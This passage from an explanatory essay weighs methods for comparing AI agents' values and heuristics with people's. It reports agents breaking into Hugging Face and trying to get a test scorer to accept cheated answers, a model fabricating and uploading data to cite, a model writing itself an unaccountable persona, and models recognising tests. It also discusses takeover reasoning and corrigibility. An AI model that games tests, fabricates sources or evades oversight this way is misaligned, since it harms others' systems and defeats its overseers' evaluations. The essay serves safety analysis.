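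These scores aren't directly comparable with Needham and colleagues' because the transcripts and questions differed. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model after finding that a set that worked well on one model could work poorly on another. The transcripts' authorship was also a misleading clue, since those written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. Among real conversations, authorship accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

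A model can also detect one sign of a test but miss another. GPT-5.4 almost never classified tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic office work, as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it did so at least 89% of the time when asked where they came from. *AI Revealed Preferences* included GPT-5.4 among its 20 models and also used GDPval, so GPT-5.4 could probably have identified that part of the study as a test.

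The study's reply is that its models had to do the work they chose and that most of the choices have no obvious right answer. This is persuasive for the models' preference for metaphors over alphabetical lists, but less so for their avoidance of obscene questions, because a model could easily guess that its developers would want it to avoid them.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice for themselves, provided that the models answer honestly. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

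*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use by starting from a real conversation. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one, so that the user's words are genuine. Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine messages removed, and the original model's family still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. Rewriting a few replies therefore doesn't remove every trace of where a conversation came from.

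Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also change it directly. Several groups have found activity that tracks whether a model represents its situation as a test, and have shown that changing this activity changes how safely the model behaves. This is strong evidence that awareness of being tested affects conduct. But an outside assessor usually can't make such changes to a commercial model, and they might also alter other behaviour she wanted to measure.

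Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models can recognise a test alongside its results. Readers can then give less weight to good conduct in a test that every model recognises. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can reveal about misbehaviour.

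The library could avoid much of the problem by letting the agent allocate a small part of the actual budget, with a librarian approving each payment, and checking whether its decisions follow the ranking from the forced-choice test. This works for common decisions with low stakes. Nobody can responsibly arrange a real fire or a real chance to steal a million pounds, so the most dangerous situations still need simulations, which a capable agent may recognise.

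### What agents did beyond their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated answers.

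People have this aim too. Students want to know how an examiner marks, and some of them cheat. But very few would break into another organisation to find out, because they also care about other people's property or at least fear the police. The agents therefore seem to have pursued a familiar, task-directed aim without the restraint most people would show.

That is still a divergence in values. Someone who ranks a good mark above a stranger's security has different values from most of us, even though everyone understands wanting a good mark. The agents' interest in the scoring also seems to have made them behave worse in this incident, so awareness of a test does not always improve behaviour.

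People had foreseen this kind of conduct. Dung described a system that collects points in a video game by circling, and Wang and colleagues studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. An observer who knew the agents' goal was to pass could have predicted that they would look for ways to cheat. Predicting the specific attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder, just as Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without knowing which moves it would make.

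It is unclear whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake or took the score as the definition of doing the job properly. An agent that wants only to do its job might stop once someone explains what the job is, but one that wants the score might continue. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

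OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour in September. According to TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*, one describes a model that made up data and uploaded it to the web to cite as a source. The model's apparent aim, to have a source for its answer, is again familiar. This is also the kind of behaviour to expect when raters reward answers that look well supported without checking the sources.

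TechRadar also describes a model that, while summarising its own progress on a task, added instructions for itself to become a different character. The character did "not answer to corporations or governments" and put the natural world ahead of civilisation's artificial constructs. This appears to be the best evidence of unusual goals in TechRadar's account, but OpenAI said that the character had no effect on the results. The passage may therefore be no better a guide to conduct than the rankings that Zhou and Ackerman tested.

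Human text is a likely source of the character, because some people hold the same opinions and the passage resembles the prompts people write to talk chatbots out of their rules. Experiments on emergent misalignment had already shown that models can adopt unruly characters after training on bad answers, but they gave much less reason to expect a model to write such a character into its own working notes.

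Published incidents can't show how often agents behave this way, because an incident is published only if somebody notices it and decides to disclose it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

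Incident reports are also more likely to reveal some motives than others. An agent that cheats to finish a task leaves evidence, such as a false citation or a break-in, that someone can find. If an agent had a strange aim that it could best serve for now by doing good work, nobody would have a reason to write a report.

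## Comparing heuristics and internal concepts with those of people

An agent can give the same answers as people but reach them differently. Suppose a mushroom club tests an agent that judges from members' photographs which mushrooms are safe to eat. On the test photographs, it is right as often as the club's best forager. The forager looks at the gills and the base of the stem, but the agent may rely on the colour of the cap, or on the kitchen tables where people tend to photograph mushrooms they are about to cook. These heuristics agree on most photographs but will disagree when someone puts a deadly mushroom on a kitchen table. To foresee such cases, an assessor has to compare the agent's mistakes with people's and, if possible, find out what happens inside the agent.

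### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two judges tend to get the same cases wrong. It starts from observed agreement, the share of cases that both judges get right or both get wrong. Two accurate judges will often agree even if their methods have nothing in common, so the measure uses kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

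κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the judges' accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose the forager and the agent are each right on 90% of photographs. By chance, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same photographs.

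With 100 photographs, each of them makes ten mistakes. They would share about one mistake by chance, and at a κ of 0.33 they share four. One more shared mistake would raise κ to 0.44, so a test of this size gives only a rough estimate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed well-known comparisons of people and image-recognition models. The confidence intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so the data were not enough to tell which was more human-like. The data did show that people's mistakes matched other people's better than models' mistakes did.

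Two judges can have a high κ without using the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same output. κ also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If the forager mistakes a toadstool for a chanterelle and the agent mistakes it for a potato, that counts as agreement. Finally, κ requires questions with right answers, which many moral questions don't have, so it is better suited to comparing heuristics than values.

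A low κ can help the club if the forager checks every verdict the agent gives, because a dangerous mistake then gets through only when both are wrong. Both are wrong on 4% of photographs when κ is 0.33, and on 1% when their mistakes are unrelated. People can foresee the agent's mistakes more easily when they are human-like, but a human checker is also more likely to make the same ones.

### Whether vision models fail where people fail

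In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found little similarity between the mistakes that people and neural networks made when sorting pictures. They used data from ten people and 16 networks that had sorted the same pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. They measured similarity with κ, which is 0 when two sorters' mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. In the largest test, each of the 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was about the same, 0.066, between people and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain's visual system. The κ between those two networks was 0.711, so they shared many mistakes with each other but few with people beyond what chance predicts.

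Some newer models have closed the gap on an easier kind of picture. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also identified. People were right 72% of the time on average, and 34 models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four of those 34 models reached it, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest, and the median κ for the other 30 was 78% of the human figure. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.068, because the 2020 study found a smaller gap on silhouettes than on the mixed pictures. On a set of pictures chosen to be unlike the models' training data, *LAION-C* (2025) found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45.

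People also vary a good deal. Among the ten who identified the silhouettes, κ ranged from 0.150 for the least similar pair to 0.812 for the most similar. A model that scores 0.3 against the group is less typical than most people, but some pairs of people agree even less than that.

A model's resemblance to people on one visual task is also weak evidence that it resembles them on another. Athreya and Malladi ranked the models on four tasks, including counting the colours in a chart and choosing which of three objects is the odd one out. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

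### Choosing what to practise

Most tests give an agent a goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, examined what people and models do when they must choose their own. Their 175 human participants played apprentice alchemists. On each of 144 turns, a participant chose one of six potions, picked two or four ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contained others. Afterwards, the participants took a surprise test on all six potions. They were not paid for learning recipes.

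Five models each played a text version 50 times. One was Centaur, which its developers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate human participants. The table gives averages.

| | Right recipe while practising | Right recipe in the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
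| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and then kept brewing that potion. Its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, always preferring the first on the list, but seldom found its recipe. People spread their practice about as widely as someone choosing evenly among five potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, though its runs varied less than people did.

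Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's behaviour as reward hacking, that is, exploiting a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems too harsh, since nothing in the game made one successful potion worth less than another. But the behaviour does show that people and these models act differently when nobody sets a goal. People went on to try potions they couldn't yet make. They may have valued learning for its own sake, or followed a heuristic such as "try something else once this gets easy", and we can't tell which from the game.

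Many people also tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, pairing the first with the second, then with the third, and so on. This way, they had to remember only the last combination, not every failure. People did this about 13 times each on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about four times. The trick is less useful to a model, which can reread the whole history of the game. But the models didn't adopt it even when the researchers shortened that history to be closer to human memory, which suggests that an agent won't necessarily pick up a human heuristic just because it has a similar limitation.

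GPT-5 was less like people than Gemini 2.5 Pro was, and it was easier to predict. Always guessing that it would choose the same potion again would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people. The models are from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The researchers also had the later GPT-5.4 play the game through the same screen as the human participants, and their conclusions did not change.

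### Advice that favours doing nothing

People commonly judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, a tendency called omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models share this bias by comparing GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all since replaced, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. They were also more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good.

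A second experiment, with 474 people, repeated the first finding and also showed that most of the models leaned towards the word "no". Suppose a man is deciding whether to tell his sister that her boyfriend is married. An adviser with omission bias would tell him not to, however he phrased the question. An adviser who leans towards "no" would say no to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?", so the advice would depend on which question he asked.

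The same biases appeared in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday quarrels from an online forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the wording of the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People made the altruistic choice about half the time, whether it required action or only leaving things as they were. The models also made it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

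The models' omission bias is an exaggerated form of a human heuristic, so people might guess its direction from their own bias. The models' bias towards answering "no" is harder to guess because people don't share it, but an observer who knows about it can use the wording of a question as one of the better clues to the answer.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias in eight models with 218 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two versions, in which doing nothing led to opposite results. In one example, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell him to. In the other version, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that chooses to do nothing both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its choices can't come from a view about what is best for the deer.

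The share of dilemmas on which a model did this ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% | 16.5% |

Some of this may come from the lean towards "no", because "no" meant doing nothing in both versions of every dilemma. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed. These produced an average rate of about 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of the original collection. A model with a low rate can also have the opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least bias towards inaction and the most towards action, saying yes in both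 versions of 22.7% of the dilemmas.

### Losing to a ring of stones

The board game Go provides the clearest case of a strong program failing where a weak human player would not. KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

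The attacker won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. Giving KataGo more computing time per move helped but did not solve the problem. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

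KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which was searching much further ahead. The rings had changed shape, but a person could easily handle all of them correctly.

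KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, whose network contained many human chess concepts. Such a program can apparently see most positions much as strong players do and still miss something a beginner would notice. Nobody would have noticed this weakness from KataGo's ordinary games, because ordinary opponents do not try to bring about a ring of stones.

The comparison is a little unfair because the attacker could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as the researchers liked, while no human champion would play that many games without changing how she plays. Nobody knows what a similar search would find in a person, though optical illusions suggest it would find some weaknesses. But an opponent can copy KataGo and search it for weaknesses, so they matter more in practice than equally odd ones in a person.

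### Finding where a difference comes from

An assessor who finds a difference needs to know what causes it, because a bad instruction is much easier to change than a bad concept. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) divides the possible sources into two layers. The foundational layer consists of the agent's architecture, memory, perception and way of representing things, and determines what it can do. The modulation layer consists of its role, objectives, interactions with others and rules, and determines how it uses those abilities. The assessor can look for the source by changing the role, the wording or the objective. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the modulation layer; otherwise, it more likely came from the foundational layer.

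Suppose the mushroom agent refuses to call any mushroom safe. The assessor tells it that the photographs are for museum labels and nobody will eat the mushrooms. If it now names the edible species correctly, it was refusing because of how it understood its job. If it still mistakes a deadly destroying angel for a puffball, a different job description is unlikely to help, and the club needs better training data or a different agent.

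She should also make some changes that ought not to matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. If new labels change the agent's answers as much as the museum story does, she can't use the story's effect to explain the agent's choices.

Molinaro and colleagues made several changes of this kind to the alchemy game. They let some models reason step by step, told some to act as the students in the original experiment, and replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words. GPT-5 kept choosing the same goal at least 95% of the time under every change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the story. Its success rate while practising was 7% with potions, 45% with acrobatic moves and 17% with nonsense words. By the two-layer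 rule, GPT-5's repetition comes from its foundations, while Claude's failure is partly due to how the researchers described the game.

The biases in moral advice show a weakness in this rule. They persisted across different ways of prompting, so an assessor would place them in the foundations. But *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth experiment, in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while neither appeared in the version with only pretraining or in Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The biases therefore came from the training meant to make the model a good assistant, which Zhang and colleagues count mainly as modulation.

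A difference that persists across new prompts isn't caused by the prompt alone, but finding out which stage of training produced it requires comparing versions of the model from different stages. GPT-5's repetition could come from post-training too. An assessor who can't get an earlier version of the model can ask its developer to run the comparison. Zhang and colleagues propose their framework on conceptual grounds and report no experiments with it, and the comparison of Llama versions covers only one model family, so neither shows how often the simple rule is wrong.

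### Sorting things as people do

Agents may also differ in how they group things. Researchers often study this by showing three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Given a white puffball, a white destroying angel and a red fly agaric, someone who sorts by colour picks the fly agaric, while someone who sorts by edibility picks the puffball. From enough choices, researchers can work out which features a person or model treats as important, even if that person or model can't name them.

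Athreya and Malladi compared models' choices with the most common human choice on 500 sets of three photographed objects. That human choice is only about 86% repeatable, so a model can't meaningfully score higher. A model that always named the same position would score 39%, and none of the seven smaller, openly available models that answer in words did better. Yet such models contain image-processing networks of a type that can sort objects in a partly human way when researchers read the networks' internal activity directly. So an agent may contain a human-like concept that has little effect on what it says.

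In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues traced part of the difference between human and model concepts to levels of abstraction. People group a spaniel with a terrier, dogs with other animals, and animals apart from tools. Vision models captured some of these levels poorly. The researchers trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices and used it to adjust the internal representations of others. The adjusted models matched people's similarity judgments more closely and performed better on unfamiliar images, which is a reason to hope that developers will want more human-like concepts for the sake of performance.

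An agent can share people's concepts without sharing their values. A poisoner, for example, tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones just as a careful cook does. But shared concepts make it easier for an assessor to guess how the agent will apply what it has learned to new cases.

### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

If different learning systems arrive at the same concepts because they learn about the same world, capable agents should develop concepts like people's without any special effort. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They used captioned pictures to test whether, when a language model represented two captions as similar, a vision model also represented the matching pictures as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, although even the best matches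 were far from perfect.

The hypothesis applies Cruz's argument about a shared world to concepts instead of values, and critics have raised several objections. Large models may resemble one another because they learn from overlapping collections of text and images. Some measures of similarity also tend to give larger networks higher scores regardless of what those networks have learned. Pictures and text also each contain information that the other leaves out. For example, a caption seldom records the exact shade of a mushroom's gills, and a photograph can't show how someone felt after eating it.

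Even if models converge with one another, they may not converge with people. The 2020 image networks agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with the ten human observers. The later silhouette results are more encouraging, but of the 34 models that beat human accuracy, only four also matched people's pattern of mistakes. If all capable systems were converging on the same picture of the world, and people shared it, models' mistakes should have become more human-like as their accuracy rose, with fewer exceptions.

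### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for its concepts directly. They usually choose a human concept, such as "poisonous", and check whether they can read it from the activity. This method, which was also used on AlphaZero, can make a network look more human than it is because it finds only concepts that people have already thought of.

Suppose the mushroom agent relies on 100 concepts, 60 of which people would recognise. Researchers test for 50 human concepts and find 45 of them. Their success rate is 90%, but they have found fewer than half of the concepts the agent relies on. They have missed 15 of the recognisable concepts and learned nothing about the 40 that no person would recognise.

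Methods that don't begin with a list only partly help. A sparse autoencoder finds components that nobody has named beforehand, but researchers then usually name them from the texts that activate them most, as they did with the "toxic persona". They name and report a component if its texts have an obvious theme, but can easily dismiss it as noise if the texts seem to have nothing in common. Similarly, a search for concepts that a model can put into words will find only those for which words exist. Even the search for unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero kept only those that could be taught.

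Researchers can learn more by measuring how much of the agent's behaviour the known concepts account for. They could remove everything from the network's activity except those concepts and count how often its verdicts stay the same. If 70% do, the other 30% depend on something the researchers haven't found. The test should include odd cases as well as typical ones. Familiar concepts might account for nearly all of KataGo's moves in ordinary games of Go and still not explain why it lets a ring of its stones be captured.

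Researchers may be able to read a concept from the agent's activity even if it has little effect on the agent's verdicts, as with the groupings in those image networks. They can check by strengthening the concept "poisonous" and seeing whether the mushroom agent rejects a puffball.

### Reading an agent's written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than a network's activity because anyone with access to it can read it. It is good evidence when it reveals something the agent had no reason to make up. If the mushroom agent writes that the find is probably edible because the table looks like one in a cookery book, the club should stop using the agent.

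Reasoning that looks sensible is weaker evidence, because the agent may have left out what decided its answer. An assessor can use the lean towards "no" to check for this. She can ask whether the man should tell his sister about the boyfriend, then ask in a separate conversation whether he should keep it from her. If the agent says no both times and gives a good moral argument each time, the wording probably decided the answer, but the agent didn't mention it in either argument. She can repeat this with other details that shouldn't matter and count how often a detail changes the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

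Reasoning can also change an agent's choices, as it did in the forced-choice tests, so the reasoning is little help in predicting what an agent will choose when deployed without it. In the alchemy game, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate at which Qwen3 32B chose the same potion again from 94% to 69%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 53% to 30%.

The more often misbehaviour shows up in an agent's reasoning, the more reassuring a clean record is. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent cheated on a task, and that honest work never looks like cheating. If the reasoning reveals 80% of cheating, finding no sign of it lowers the probability to about 2%. If the reasoning reveals only 20%, the probability falls only to about 8%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehaviour than before, so finding nothing in it is less reassuring.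 Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because an open admission is as strong a sign of misbehaviour as it was before.

An assessor who can see neither the network nor its reasoning can still test a case on which two possible rules give different answers, as the refund shop could. If she suspects that the network relies on the kitchen tables in the photographs, she can photograph the same destroying angel mushroom on a table and in a wood, and compare the network's answers.

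## How much divergence can be accepted

Suppose a water company wants an agent to help run its reservoirs. The company's assessor has found that the agent's choices usually match the engineers', but that it makes some of them using rules no engineer would use. She has to decide whether the company can accept this. On the strictest view, even a small error in a powerful agent's values would be fatal. Other writers think an agent with strange values can be safe if it follows instructions and refuses certain actions.

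### The argument that any error is fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strict view. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument of their book in four steps:

1. Agents trained with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such agents want most is a world that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligent agent of this kind could take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants most.
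4. So if anyone builds one, it will do that.

Training may or may not produce such drives. If it does, the agent could destroy people without hating them, just as an engineer can flood a valley without hating the field mice in it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent would want a great many resources because at least one of its many drives is likely to be open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better.

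The argument that strange drives would lead to a worthless world depends on value fragility, the claim that an agent with slightly wrong values would leave almost nothing of value if it pursued them with enough power. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* gives some of Yudkowsky's examples. An agent with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, and one that did not value consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

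For example, suppose a good life needs both comfort (c) and friendship (f), and its value is c × f, so a life that lacks either is worth nothing. With 100 units of effort to divide, the best split is 50 each, which gives a value of 2,500. Now suppose an agent has learned to score lives by c + 0.9f instead. If it must choose between a life with 50 of each and one with 45 of comfort and 48 of friendship, it picks the better one, just as people would. But if it can divide the 100 units itself, it will put them all into comfort, because a unit of comfort adds 1 to its score and a unit of friendship adds only 0.9. The resulting life scores 100 but is worth 0 because it has no friendship.

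A different small error would do almost no harm. An agent that scored lives by c<sup>0.55</sup> × f<sup>0.45</sup> would put 55 units into comfort and 45 into friendship, for a value of 2,475, or 99% of the best possible. Unlike the other agent, this one still needs some of everything that people need. Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's similar point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. He adds that nobody has yet worked out rigorously when slightly wrong values lead to worthless worlds.

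If small differences in values lead to catastrophe, the differences between people should too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith also has friends who see nothing wrong with spending eternity in a machine that supplies perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky would count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects that many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. Value fragility is therefore mainly an argument against giving anyone unlimited power, though it applies more strongly to agents that differ from us more than we differ from one another.

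### Safety that rests on how an agent treats actions

In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that an agent with slightly wrong long-term aims would ruin the world if it pursued them hard enough, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an agent. He thinks developers should aim for agents that follow instructions safely, which includes letting people correct them and switch them off, a property researchers call corrigibility. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an agent that people could trust to run the universe without ever accepting correction. A sovereign with perfect values would not be corrigible, because it could do more good by taking control than by leaving fallible people in charge.

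The safety of a corrigible agent depends much more on which actions it rules out than on what outcomes it wants. An honest person, for example, refuses to lie today even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. She rules out dishonest actions, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies, and chooses among the remaining actions for other reasons. Carlsmith hopes that agents can rule out seizing power or resisting shutdown in the same way, whatever else they want.

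Errors in an agent's values matter less when the agent uses those values to rule out options than when it maximises them. An image classifier can sort cats well despite odd mistakes, but the picture it rates most cat-like might look nothing like a cat. Carlsmith imagines an agent that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in other cases. The agent is still safe if the two also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

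Suppose the reservoir agent doesn't care about people but refuses to release water if it would wet the churchyard wall. The church is the lowest building in the valley, so the agent never floods a house. Its motive is absurd, but the village is safe as long as no one builds houses below the church.

Carlsmith also points out that an agent may have some reason to take over and still decide against it. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −10, and breaking its instructions at −5 whatever happens, while doing nothing is worth 0. If its chance of success is p, the expected value of trying is

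100p − 10(1 − p) − 5

This is positive only if p is above about 14%. The company can therefore keep the agent safe by restricting what it can do, without changing its values. But if the agent becomes more capable and p rises to 99%, it will attempt a takeover with the same values. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as having practically no downside for the agent, which might be true of a superintelligence but need not be true of the less powerful agents that come before it.

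The main gap he finds in the strict argument concerns corrigibility. To show that strange drives make corrigible agents dangerous, someone would have to argue that a slightly wrong way of choosing actions, which works in training, would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking elsewhere. An agent that behaves oddly in some situations may behave well in the ones that matter, or its odd behaviour may be harmless. He says nobody has properly argued that corrigibility is fragile. That weakens the case for certain doom, but it isn't evidence that corrigibility is robust.

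Later events count somewhat against his optimism. He hoped that future agents would follow instructions about as reliably as those of 2025, and that this would be enough to get a great deal of useful work from them. But his proposal relies on agents rejecting harmful actions, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 failed to do so. They were taking a cybersecurity test, where attacking computers may have seemed part of the job, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary work.

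### Permitted routes to harm

One of Carlsmith's own reservations is that an agent with a long-term goal and a list of forbidden actions may find a permitted action that is just as harmful. If the company tells the reservoir agent to earn as much as it can from hydroelectricity and never to open a gate by more than 50 cm, the agent may open a gate by 50 cm and leave it open for twice as long. If it is forbidden to flood the valley itself, it may set up another agent that will. Human-like concepts don't solve this problem, because an agent with an ordinary idea of honesty might find an honest way to take control.

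A more capable agent may also search harder for such routes. When Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on his argument in December 2025, a listener suggested that people who agree about ordinary cases would disagree badly about the strange options that a thorough search finds. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good place to look for problems, but thought it less serious for an agent that only has to reject certain actions than for one that maximises something.

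Developers also have to decide how much weight to give a prohibition. If they give it too little, a large enough gain will outweigh it. But an agent absolutely prohibited from risking a flood may never release water, since every release carries some tiny risk. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, which leaves developers to find a weight in between.

The researcher Max Harms argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that giving an agent both a useful goal and corrigibility is fragile, because the goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction. He proposes training agents to have corrigibility as their only goal. Carlsmith's version comes close to this, since his agent would pursue a long-term result only because its current instructions require it, so an order to stop would replace the order to continue. A commenter on his essay doubts that training would produce such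 an agent, and expects it to produce one that treats a possible order to stop as an obstacle to finishing its task.

Strange motives add to these difficulties because it is hard to foresee how such motives will apply in a new case. The engineers, for example, would not think of the churchyard wall when planning new houses. A strange drive might also give an agent a reason to behave well until it has the power to do something else. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that how developers train a young AI has little bearing on what it will pursue once it matures.

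Carlsmith replies that developers can try to avoid changing an agent's abilities and its options at the same time. They would make it more capable while it has no chance to do serious harm, test it at that level, and only then give it more power. He compares this to getting to know someone well before giving them an important job, and not giving them a mind-altering drug when they start. Another listener at his talk objects that companies in a race might switch to a new kind of system and put it in charge within weeks. Carlsmith concedes that safety methods developed for the old kind might then fail. He wants to use moderately capable agents to find a better way of building the next ones, so that nobody has to rely on a superintelligence with strange drives.

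### Almost always acceptable to almost everyone

Minai proposes a standard he calls bounded alignment. An agent meets it if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, even if not ideal, to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He thinks we should expect no more of artificial agents than of well-behaved people and trained animals. A robot waiter that needed approval for every decision would be worse than useless, so it needs some independence and imagination, and it must keep learning. But the same qualities would let it deceive and disobey, and what it learns later could undo its early training.

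The word "almost" doesn't specify how serious the exceptions can be or who they affect. If an agent's behaviour is acceptable in 99.9% of cases, a million decisions will include 1,000 unacceptable ones, which could be anything from a rude reply to a flood. "Almost everyone" could also exclude the same people every time, such as a family whose farm floods whenever the agent lowers the reservoir. We tolerate human mistakes partly because one person can do only limited damage. But if copies of one agent run 200 reservoirs, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

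Minai doubts that tests or off switches will keep generally intelligent agents under control, and concludes that we must either accept the risk or hope that such agents never arrive. He therefore estimates that bounded alignment is the best anyone can achieve. A company could agree with this estimate and still decide that a boundedly aligned agent isn't good enough to operate a dam.

### Why likeness is not safety

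Making agents more like people might reduce any risk from strange values, but it may not make the agents safe. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of artificial moral agent and argues that each would be dangerous in its own way.

An inhuman agent applies moral rules without understanding them as people do. Suppose its developers tell it to ignore any preference for making others suffer, and define suffering by signs of distress such as screaming and weeping. It might then stop parents from sending a badly behaved child to their room.

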